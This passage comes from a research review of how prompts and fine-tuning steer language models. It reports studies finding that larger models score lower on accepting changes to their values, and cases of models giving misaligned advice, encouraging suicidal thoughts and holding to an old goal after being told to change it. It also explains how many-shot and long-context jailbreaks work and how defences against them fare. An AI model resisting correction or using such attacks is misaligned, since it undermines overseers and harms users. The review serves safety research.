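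Models still failed to fully adopt one persona. When they played the authoritarian left, their economic answers moved left, but only about half of their social answers were authoritarian, which is no better than chance, even at 27B. The larger models could give authoritarian answers, since most of their social answers were authoritarian when they played the authoritarian right. Refusals don't explain the failure either, since a search found refusal phrases in only 0.04% of the explanations for these social answers.

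Some responses that the test counts as failures to be authoritarian may reflect a sensible interpretation of the persona. One 27B response rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity, as many authoritarian socialists would. A model can therefore seem hard to steer because its interpretation of the instruction differs from the one used in scoring.

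Asking for neutrality also had a limited effect. When told to be centrist, the 27B model chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 21% of economic statements, down from 61%. But 64% of its answers leaned left, compared with 71% before. A developer who wanted a politically neutral assistant would have got one that expressed nearly the same opinions more mildly.

Instructions to drop safeguards also still have some effect. Debevc and colleagues told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In chat, the instruction increased agreement with a statement about racial superiority in all 12 model variants, by an average of 1.32 steps on a four-option scale. They chose this example because the change was large, and they don't treat it as evidence of a successful jailbreak. The result resembles the earlier GPT-4 results, but it comes from models of at most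 32B parameters and provides little evidence about how the largest commercial models respond to requests for serious harm.

### When post-training makes steering harder

Post-training made models easier to steer in the power-seeking experiment, but *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) argues that it can also make them harder to steer, because training a model to be a helpful and harmless assistant makes other roles harder for it to play. A user may ask the model to play a six-year-old child or a struggling student and still get articulate, knowledgeable answers.

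These findings are compatible if post-training strengthens both g and h. It teaches the model to follow instructions and also gives it a new habit, the assistant's usual manner. That habit supports a request to be transparent and accept human overrides, but works against a request to write like a confused child. Even the suffix that encouraged power-seeking appealed to finishing the task, which assistants learn to do. How easily a model can be steered in one direction is therefore a poor guide to how easily it can be steered in another.

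*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) found that personas affected instruction-following scores in Qwen2.5 models of every size tested from 0.5B to 14B, while reasoning became less sensitive to personas as models grew. It would be useful if a larger model could change its manner without reasoning worse. But a change in an instruction-following score doesn't show that the model adopted the persona well, because the persona might have interfered with the other instructions.

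### Do larger models accept changes to their values?

Steering would become harder if larger models developed firmer values and opposed changes to them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in 23 models. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, using a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a number to each outcome, called its utility, that represents how strongly the model prefers it.

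Larger models had more coherent preferences. They less often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the probability of such a cycle was below 1% for the largest models. A single set of utilities also predicted larger models' choices better.

To test whether models would accept new values, the researchers described futures in which one of the model's preferences had reversed. Suppose a model strongly prefers A to B but only slightly prefers C to D. If it rates a future in which it prefers B to A as much worse than one in which it prefers D to C, it is protecting its stronger preference. The researchers calculated

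corrigibility score = correlation between the size of each reversal and the utility of the future that contains it

A lower score means the model is less willing to accept large changes to its values. Scores fell as models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues call the pattern concerning but say it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

Part of the decline may come from better measurement. A small model with inconsistent preferences would tend to score near zero because its answers are noisy, so its score isn't good evidence of openness to change. The test also measures how a model rates a hypothetical future, not whether it follows an instruction, so a model could rate a change as undesirable and still make it when asked. The researchers also changed a model's values by training it on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias,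 including in new scenarios.

Newer tests raise doubts about whether coherence depends on size. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote better and worse versions of each, forming a seven-step sequence. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should choose each improved version at least as often as the one before it. The table shows the percentage of sequences in which each of three GPT-5.4 models did so at every step.

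| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |

Reasoning helped every model, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. The mid-sized model, Mini, was the most coherent in both columns. The measure is strict, because one small dip makes a whole sequence fail, but that alone doesn't explain why Mini beat the full model.

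Simpler tests still find coherent preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities that correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of new choices by seven recent models. Qwen3.5-9B, at 93.6%, was almost as predictable as the rest. But the paper mainly found a gap between the preferences models state and how they behave, which weakens any argument that a model with coherent stated preferences will resist correction in practice.

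### Obedience as a design choice

Developers also decide how steerable they want a model to be. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's guidance around five values and called for models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach".

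That faithfulness has limits, because OpenAI sets firm safety boundaries that neither developers nor users can override. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the constraints set by both OpenAI and the developer. The design aims to make models highly steerable within these limits by people authorised to direct them. A new section on context describes how a model should use earlier conversations and other evidence to understand what people want.

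OpenAI explained earlier in 2026 why it doesn't want models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be making moral decisions for everyone who used them. It prefers a chain of command, even if some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. This policy depends heavily on the boundaries being right and on the model recognising who is giving the instructions.

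The Model Spec update may change less than its new structure suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to make difficult decisions. For example, a request to discuss a dangerous chemical could come from a safety officer or from someone planning an attack, and a model that can't tell which can't decide how to respond just by being faithful to the user's intent.

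## Are larger models more easily turned by many harmful examples?

Many-shot jailbreaking steers a model with a long series of examples in which an assistant answers harmful requests, rather than with a harmful instruction. The examples contradict the model's training, as they do in a flipped-label test, but here they contradict behaviour that developers trained deliberately, namely refusing such requests. If larger models' ability to override what they learned in training also makes them easier to corrupt, this attack should work better on them.

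### How many examples it takes

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack mainly on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that were harmful for four kinds of request.

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
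| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Eight examples had almost no effect, so a developer who tested only short prompts would have missed the problem. The rates of harmful responses were still rising at 205 examples. But about eight examples of an assistant insulting its users were enough to make Claude 2.0 do the same more than half the time.

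The researchers also asked five models yes-or-no questions designed to reveal psychopathic traits. With about 128 examples, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time. Mistral 7B is a small model, so small size alone doesn't protect a model. Size might still affect how many examples it takes to change a model's answers.

### The power law

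A success rate can stay near zero while the probability of a harmful answer rises a thousandfold. Anil and colleagues therefore measured the negative log-probability of harmful answers, which falls as those answers become more likely. On average it followed a power law:

negative log-probability = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples. C sets the intercept, which measures the model's initial resistance, and the exponent α measures how fast examples reduce that resistance. K is the floor that the curve approaches as the prompt grows. The Bayesian account used a curve of the same shape for a model's surprise at each new example.

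Suppose K is 0, C is 10 and α is 0.5. With one example, the value is 10, which for a one-word answer means a probability of about 0.005%. With 100 examples, it is 10 ÷ √100 = 1, or a probability of about 37%. When K is 0, the value reaches 1 at n = C^(1/α), so changing C has a very different effect from changing α.

| C | α | Examples needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 400 |
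| 10 | 0.3 | about 2,150 |

Doubling the intercept C quadruples the number of examples the attacker needs, while cutting the exponent α from 0.5 to 0.3 multiplies it by more than 20. Raising C only delays the attack, but if α were zero, extra examples would have no effect. Raising the floor K above 1 would also stop the attack, because no number of examples could then bring the value down to 1.

The measure is harder to interpret for long answers. Each word adds to the total, so the values for replies to harmful requests ran into the hundreds. A model could readily comply and still give a low probability to one particular wording. For these replies, a falling curve shows that the model is moving towards harmful answers, but not when it will start to write them.

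### Larger models gave way faster in one family

Anil and colleagues fitted the power law to models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all of which had gone through reinforcement learning after pretraining. The larger models tended to need fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, and on many tasks they had larger exponents. In the invented example, this would be like raising the exponent from 0.3 towards 0.5.

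This is the most direct evidence that the attack gets easier as models grow, but it is a narrow basis for a general claim. The models all came from one developer in 2023. The researchers labelled the sizes from "tiny" to "huge" without giving parameter counts, so outsiders can't calculate how much the exponent rises when a model becomes ten times larger. A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and reached similar conclusions. But that replication used only Claude 2.0, so it didn't test the effect of size.

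The paper's own results on harmless tasks also complicate the claim. The researchers tested an older line of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Here a different formula fitted well:

negative log-probability = a term that depends on the number of examples + a term that depends on model size

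Under this formula, larger models do better at every prompt length, but an extra example helps large and small models by the same amount because the exponent doesn't depend on size. The formula did not fit the psychopathy questions, so the effect of size seems to vary with the task. Larger models may learn only some behaviours from examples faster than smaller models do.

### The same curve on harmless tasks

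The main evidence linking this attack to ordinary in-context learning is the similar shape of their curves. When Anil and colleagues gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 up to hundreds of examples from six harmless tests of knowledge and reasoning, its performance also followed power laws. If the same mechanism produces both curves, a developer may struggle to block the attack without making the model worse at learning from legitimate examples.

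The researchers also showed how such a curve could arise, using a simplified model in which one attention head averages information from all the examples. As the number of examples, n, grows, the average stabilizes, and the gap between the expected success rate and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This happens whether or not the examples are harmful.

This makes the resemblance between the curves easier to explain, but it also makes the resemblance weaker evidence that both come from the same process. Many processes that average over examples would produce a curve like this, so the two curves could come from separate processes. Arora and colleagues also found that other formulas fit such curves about as well as a power law does. A better test is to train a model to resist harmful examples and check whether it still learns from harmless ones.

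### Training against the attack

Anil and colleagues first tracked the power law during ordinary post-training. Both supervised training on good responses and reinforcement learning raised the intercept, but neither lowered the exponent. The models started out less likely to give a harmful answer, but further examples weakened their resistance as fast as before.

Next, the researchers trained models specifically against the attack, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples, and tested them on prompts with up to about 30. Again the intercept rose and the exponent barely changed, whether the training was supervised or used reinforcement learning. The floor, K, didn't change significantly either. The researchers also checked whether the intercept looked higher only because reinforcement learning had changed how concentrated the model's probabilities were. Adjusting for this had only a small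 effect.

A higher intercept may be enough for a product that accepts only short prompts. But attackers can combine many-shot jailbreaking with other techniques that lower the intercept again, so Anil and colleagues doubted that such training would protect models in the long run.

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, who had also worked on the original study, got a better result. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Some were attacks followed by a proper refusal or a polite answer, and others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles. They also tested input sanitisation, in which the company running the model strips out any text in a user's message that imitates the markers separating the user's turns from the assistant's.

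The table shows the percentage of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after the longest attacks, which had 48 examples, or 28 in the third set of harmful requests.

| Test | Original model | With sanitisation | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 4 | 27 | 100 |
| Harmful requests, first set | 56 | 99 | 98 |
| Harmful requests, second set | 71 | 100 | 99 |
| Harmful requests, third set | 79 | 100 | 96 |

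Unlike the earlier defences, the training flattened the slope, which reflects the exponent. On insults, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so extra examples no longer made an insult more likely. On the second and third sets of harmful requests, it became slightly positive, so extra examples made the harmful answer less likely. On the first set, it was still −0.011. From that slope, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, in a prompt roughly four times as long as their version of the model could accept.

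Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier study by Anil and colleagues to the kinds of attack in their own training data, which included versions altered to survive sanitisation. Attack length may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten examples and tested on more, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested on no more than 48. Their test therefore doesn't show that the protection extends to attacks longer than those in the training data, which defeated the earlier defences.

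The training left the model's ability to learn from harmless examples intact. On a task that required working out an unstated rule about sequences of ones and zeros, the trained model did essentially as well as the original. It also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous. However, its style changed, and automated judges more often preferred the original model's replies in long, harmless conversations. These results suggest that developers can reduce the vulnerability without losing in-context learning, at least in one 8B model.

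Sanitisation may protect larger models less well. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked partly because their small model couldn't make sense of the altered attacks, which a more capable model might be able to do.

### Where a warning goes in the prompt

Developers can also defend a model by adding text to the prompt, which requires no training. Anil and colleagues tested two versions of this defense on Claude 2.0 against attacks with 205 examples. Placing 20 examples of refusals before the attack cut its success rate only from 61% to 54%. Placing a warning both before and after the attack cut it to 2%. They didn't measure whether the warning made the model less helpful with ordinary requests.

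The two defences also differed in position, so the comparison doesn't by itself show that warnings work better than examples. The refusals came before a long attack, while part of the warning came last. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested position directly in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* by moving a single example of a refusal around the prompt. On HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 63.5% of the time with no defence, 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it after the final question.

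A single example of a refusal can therefore work nearly as well as the warning if it comes last. This fits the earlier flipped-label results, in which models gave most weight to the examples nearest the question. The effect of order also favours the defender, because a company that runs a model can always add text after the user's message.

The defence worked on other models too, although some were already fairly resistant. With 32 examples, it reduced the attack's success rate from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a test with 256 examples, the rate on DeepSeek-V3 fell from 12.1% to at most 2.5%. Scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed, and neither did the rate at which the Llama model refused harmless requests. The exact numbers may not be fully reliable, since the paper gives 39.5% as the undefended rate for Qwen2.5-7B with 32 examples in one place and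 with 256 in another.

Chen and colleagues explain the attack as a kind of temporary fine-tuning. They found that as the number of examples grew from one to 16, the Llama and Qwen models' internal activations for a harmful question moved steadily from the region typical of harmful prompts to that typical of harmless ones. They argue mathematically that the examples act like training steps on harmful data, and that the added refusal acts like a step in the opposite direction.

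The measured drift supports the idea that the effects of examples accumulate. The mathematical argument is less secure, because it uses an approximation that holds only for small changes, and hundreds of harmful examples may cause a large one. The argument also can't fully explain the defence, because these models process a prompt from left to right. A refusal placed after the question can't alter the activations already computed for that question, so it must work by affecting the reply that follows.

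### Length may matter more than content

All of these accounts assume that the model learns from the content of the harmful examples. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) challenge that assumption. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes with 50 harmful requests, in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, and checked whether the models gave harmful answers.

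As the number of examples grew, the success rate in most models rose early, fell, and then rose again near the maximum length. When the researchers filled prompts of the same length with different numbers of examples, the success rate depended mainly on the length. Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and worked better in the Llama models. Even meaningless filler text could be as effective as harmful examples. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that long, harmless text made Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

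If filler works as well as harmful examples, the attack can't depend entirely on a model copying the examples. That would weaken the link with in-context learning. However, most of Kim and colleagues' prompts also contained an instruction meant to get round the model's safety training. With a safe instruction, the models largely resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. In the terms used earlier, the malicious instruction may have supplied g, while the long text reduced h, the model's tendency to refuse. In the attack that Anil and colleagues studied, only the examples supplied g.

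Post-training may also explain part of the disagreement. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, harmful examples made harmful answers more likely and harmless examples did not, as expected if the model were learning from the examples. Instruction tuning made the model more resistant to harmful examples but less resistant to harmless ones. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, which may have taught the model to resist harmful examples without teaching it to keep refusing in very long prompts.

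Larger Llama models were more vulnerable to the filler text than smaller ones. This matches the trend in the Claude 2.0 family but doesn't replicate it, because meaningless text contains no harmful behaviour to learn. Larger models could be more vulnerable to filler because their safety training is less effective in long prompts, even if they learn no faster from examples.

### The size effect has not been retested

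Nobody appears to have repeated the original comparison on a newer model family, measuring the exponent for harmful examples at several sizes. Arora and colleagues came closest, fitting curves for models of very different sizes and including a new set of many-shot attacks. But they wanted to know which formula fitted best, not whether harmful examples sway larger models faster.

Research on jailbreaks in general gives little support to the idea that larger models are easier to break. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reports that vulnerability falls steeply with size within the Llama and Qwen families. Wrapping the harmful requests in known jailbreak templates multiplied the odds of success by about 5 to 18 in every model (a rise of 1.7 to 2.9 in log-odds). Automated judges agreed less often when attacks succeeded more often, but the gap between sizes remained after a check for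 this. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), average vulnerability fell from 0.784 in models with 150 million parameters to 0.491 in models with one billion.

The trend isn't universal. *JailBound* (2026) found that attacks succeeded most often on mid-sized models in three families: the 14B Qwen2.5, the 9B Qwen3.5 and the 12B Gemma. Even so, none of these three papers suggests that vulnerability simply grows with scale.

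These results don't necessarily contradict the finding on Claude 2.0. Suppose a small model has a C of 10 and an exponent of 0.3, and a larger one has a C of 20 and an exponent of 0.5. The larger model is more resistant up to about 32 examples and less resistant after that, so which model looks safer depends on the length of the attack. The larger model reaches a value of 1 at 400 examples, while the small model reaches it at about 2,150. Only a test that varies both model size and the number of examples could show whether real models behave this way.

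Developers' own safety reports from 2026 don't answer this question. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer trajectories, and attributes this to new training techniques. But a long conversation or task isn't the same as a prompt full of harmful examples, and an overall comparison between two models isn't enough to calculate an exponent. The models also differ in much more than size.

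General robustness can improve while a related weakness gets worse. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but is slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to prefill, in which someone else writes the start of the model's reply. Like a many-shot attack, a prefill attack presents the model with harmful words as if an assistant had already written them.

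## Can the prompt change a model's values as well as its answers?

A many-shot attack succeeds when the model answers the harmful request at the end of the prompt. It would be worse if the same text also changed how the model handled unrelated questions or what it did when it had tools. Blocking harmful answers would not prevent those changes.

Any such change would last only while the text stayed in the model's context, but that can be a long time, because some coding agents run for thousands of steps in a session.

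### Imitation, role-play and value change

Suppose a prompt contains eight exchanges in which an assistant tells people to gamble their savings. If the model then gives reckless advice about money, it may only be imitating a pattern. If its advice about friendship and health is also reckless, it may be playing a role for as long as the prompt seems to call for it. If its values had changed, the model would also stand by its advice when challenged, reason from the same priorities in other tasks, and act on them.

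Unrelated questions can rule out simple imitation, but they can't separate role-play from a shift in values, because a model playing a reckless adviser might give reckless answers about everything. The tests in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) come closer to separating the two. The researchers had models play historical figures with outdated beliefs, such as Charles Darwin, who would have accepted that an invisible ether carries light. They wrote such a claim into the model's reply, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

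Finally, they trained a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether the model represents a statement as true. A score of 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. The table shows how three kinds of fine-tuning affected Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
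| Longer character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompting alone made the model identify as the character every time. But like the 300 answers, it barely changed what the model represented as true. After training on those answers, the model often withdrew a claim when challenged but stayed in character, as one would expect from role-play. The persona experiments of Bigelow and colleagues measured only answers to a questionnaire, so they can't rule out role-play either.

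The comparison is limited because the model trained on harmful advice was tested on different statements from the others, including denials of historical atrocities. The probe may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds. And a belief about the ether isn't a value, so these results don't show that prompts affect values as little as they affect beliefs.

A model can also keep its defaults when it plays a role. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models play characters in 40 stories and compared each decision with the model's choice without the persona. For about three-quarters of the choices, the model's default was something the character might do. Where the two differed, the model was usually more cautious than the character.

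### What discussion and reading do

Those experiments gave the models a character to play. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) assigned no personas and tested whether ordinary activities would shift a model's views. They recorded a model's view on a question, gave it something to do, and asked again.

In some trials, two models debated a moral dilemma or whether to answer a risky request, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing or researched a political topic online. The researchers also measured behaviour by having models choose actions, often with simulated tools. For example, a model that supports veganism might pick a vegan restaurant.

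The table gives rounded percentages for how often each model changed its stated view, followed by how often it changed its action. The persuasion column covers arguments based on facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 / 41 | 73 / 43 | 14 / 10 | 2 / 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 / 40 | 27 / 38 | 18 / 18 | 11 / 15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24 / 18 | 24 / 19 | 7 / 16 | 5 / 11 |
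| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44 / 24 | 38 / 25 | 12 / 9 | 10 / 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13 / 26 | 10 / 24 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27 / 23 | 11 / 25 |

Behaviour also changed, but at a different rate from stated views. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its opinions, while GPT-5 changed its opinions more often. When Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion, stated views changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A short test that measures only stated opinions could therefore miss much of the effect.

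The highest figures need careful interpretation because, for the risky requests, the researchers chose cases where one model had complied and the other had refused. Some of the changes were probably towards caution, since Claude often refused and may have persuaded its partner that a request was harmful. Changing one's mind is also not always a fault, because a good adviser takes relevant facts into account.

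The models' stated views moved towards the politics of whatever they had read. This is harder to defend as open-mindedness, because nobody had asked them to reconsider anything. To find out why it happened, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most relevant to each survey question. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its view in 83% to 90% of cases, even with 200 sentences missing. They conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its specific information. But the relevant sentences on their own also changed Grok 4's view in 77% to 90% of cases, so either the framing or the specific information seems to have been enough. These figures come from only ten questions and three conservative texts.

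### Eight pieces of bad advice

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly on unrelated questions. Researchers first saw it after fine-tuning. Afonin and colleagues then found that examples in a prompt could produce it without changing the weights. They explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling a model to prioritise the context made the misalignment worse.

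Liu, Wang and colleagues examined which features of the prompt matter in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026). They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight answers containing risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, then asked it 35 questions on subjects such as wishes, philosophy and creative writing. When the bad answers appeared as an assistant's earlier replies, 29% of the new answers were misaligned after the financial advice and 31% after the sports advice. When the same words appeared as documents to consult, the rates were about 1%.

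One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the sample replies, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home. After the documents, it suggested learning a few phrases and getting to know people.

The model seems to have responded to a cue to continue in the same manner. In a related test, an instruction to continue the style of the documents raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 68%. When the documents contained sensible advice instead, the same instruction produced no misaligned answers, so the harmful content was necessary too. Labelling the exchanges as negative examples also brought the rate to zero.

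More examples did not strengthen the effect. With financial advice, the rate fell from 41% after two examples to 8% after 64, as refusals became more common. This is the opposite of the many-shot power law, but Liu and colleagues used a single set of examples here, so they can't separate the effect of the number of examples from that of their content or length.

Models also differed greatly. After the financial advice, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 11% of the time and Kimi K2.5 2% of the time. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but each gave only 32 answers in that test, so a true rate of up to about 9% is hard to rule out.

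In these results, the model does more than imitate advice about money, but its behavior looks more like playing a role in response to the prompt than a lasting change in values. Gemini gave misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time under two attacks that told it to continue the harmful pattern. When a system message described the harmful text as untrusted evidence, Gemini gave no misaligned answers in 105 tries for each combination of attack and topic. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to the message might succeed more often.

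### When training changes the weights

Fine-tuning can have larger effects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that a 7B OLMo 3 model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time.

Harmful fine-tuning also spreads damage differently from prompting. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's activations. After harmful fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Prompting a model to adopt a persona did not produce this pattern. The researchers take this as evidence against the popular view that harmful fine-tuning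 gives a model an evil persona.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports a version of that view. It identifies a persona-related part of a model's activations that exists before fine-tuning. Blocking that part during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, which is strong evidence that it contributes to misalignment in the cases tested. The disagreement may partly reflect the training data, because Li and colleagues found similar internal changes after training on bad medical and financial advice but quite different ones after training on insecure code.

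Framing matters in training as well as in prompts. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, but this mostly doesn't happen when the same code is presented as material for a security course.

### Drift over long conversations

A model's character can also change without any harmful examples. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of three models of 27B to 70B parameters when they answered normally and when they played 275 roles. They used the difference to measure how closely a model resembles its usual assistant character, then tracked the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns.

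The models stayed close to their usual assistant character when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Across many role prompts, models further from the assistant character were moderately more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn.

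The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the scale, but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply. This suggests that the drift was mostly a response to the current message, not simply a build-up over time, though earlier turns influence what the user says next.

Long coding sessions also affect how models talk about themselves. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of a session of 9,643 agent steps and asked 23 models questions such as which programming language was their favourite. A model that would normally deny having preferences might choose Python instead. Compared with meaningless text of the same length, the session lowered 17 models' scores by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The effect appeared early and didn't build up steadily, and one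 short reminder largely removed it.

This is a change in manner, and having a favourite language hardly counts as a corrupted value. The measured size of the change also depends on the judge. Over a larger set of 57 sessions, automated judges disagreed even about the direction of the average shift.

Values set by a prompt can fade as well. *VALUEFLOW* gave models a strong instruction for or against benevolence at the start of a 100-turn conversation, and the effect weakened over the conversation. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) steered an assistant and a simulated user towards opposing values. The side that matched the assistant's original leaning often prevailed, and steering that looked successful early on often faded or reversed. In these cases the prompt's influence weakened while the model's original leanings persisted, so a long conversation can restore a model's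 defaults as well as erode them.

### Do the answers measure values at all?

A sceptic could say that a questionnaire only measures which answer best fits the preceding text. On this view, a model prompted with a conservative book gives conservative answers because they plausibly continue the text, and no underlying preference has changed.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' stated preferences differ from those their choices reveal, and that their values look more or less consistent depending on how researchers ask. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour in scenarios built from the same statements, and found that the descriptions predicted the behaviour poorly.

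Context can affect models' actions as well as their answers to questionnaires. It changed their tool choices in the experiments by Geng and colleagues, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found changes over a longer series of decisions. In the second study, models ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages pressing them to cut emissions instead. But every model newer than GPT-4o-mini kept almost perfectly to the profit goal for 30 steps.

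The researchers then had newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, although both had resisted direct pressure. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted across the experiments. How often a model obeyed the system prompt over a contradictory user message poorly predicted whether it would resist.

In another test, after 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing profit, rather like the 3-year-olds who kept sorting by colour. With extended reasoning, Claude usually switched to the new goal.

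So the effect isn't confined to questionnaires, but a weaker version of the sceptical argument still holds. A trade, like a questionnaire answer, is a response to the text in the context, and the profit goal came from the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that a transcript can override an assigned goal, but not that it can replace values instilled in training. This distinction might not matter much to an investor whose money went into the wrong shares, but it matters for choosing a remedy.

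### Do larger or more heavily trained models hold firmer?

Larger models often resist social pressure better when a question has a checkable answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested twelve models against a unanimous but wrong majority. Size strongly predicted whether a model could solve the tasks alone (a rank correlation of 0.95), but not how often it conformed, where the relationship wasn't significant. Larger models resisted the majority mainly on tasks they could solve alone. That helps little with moral dilemmas, which have no checkable answer.

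Other findings on size are mixed:

- *AMEL* (2026) measured how far earlier messages bias a model's later judgments. The bias was slightly smaller in larger Claude models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro showed more of it than the smaller Flash.
- Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me!*, tested 17 models on medical questions. Scale reduced some problems in conversation, but larger models were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion after first declining to answer.
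- *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested how contextual cues affect choices such as whether to buy a premium product. Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as the 4B version, while the two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones.

More post-training doesn't reliably make a model harder to shift with a prompt. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven models of 7B to 9B before and after post-training. Depending on the model, a persona's average effect on its answers after post-training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times the effect before. Among recent commercial models, Ding and colleagues found the strongest drift in Claude Opus 5 and almost none in GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between. All three had extensive post-training, so the type of training probably matters more than the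 amount.

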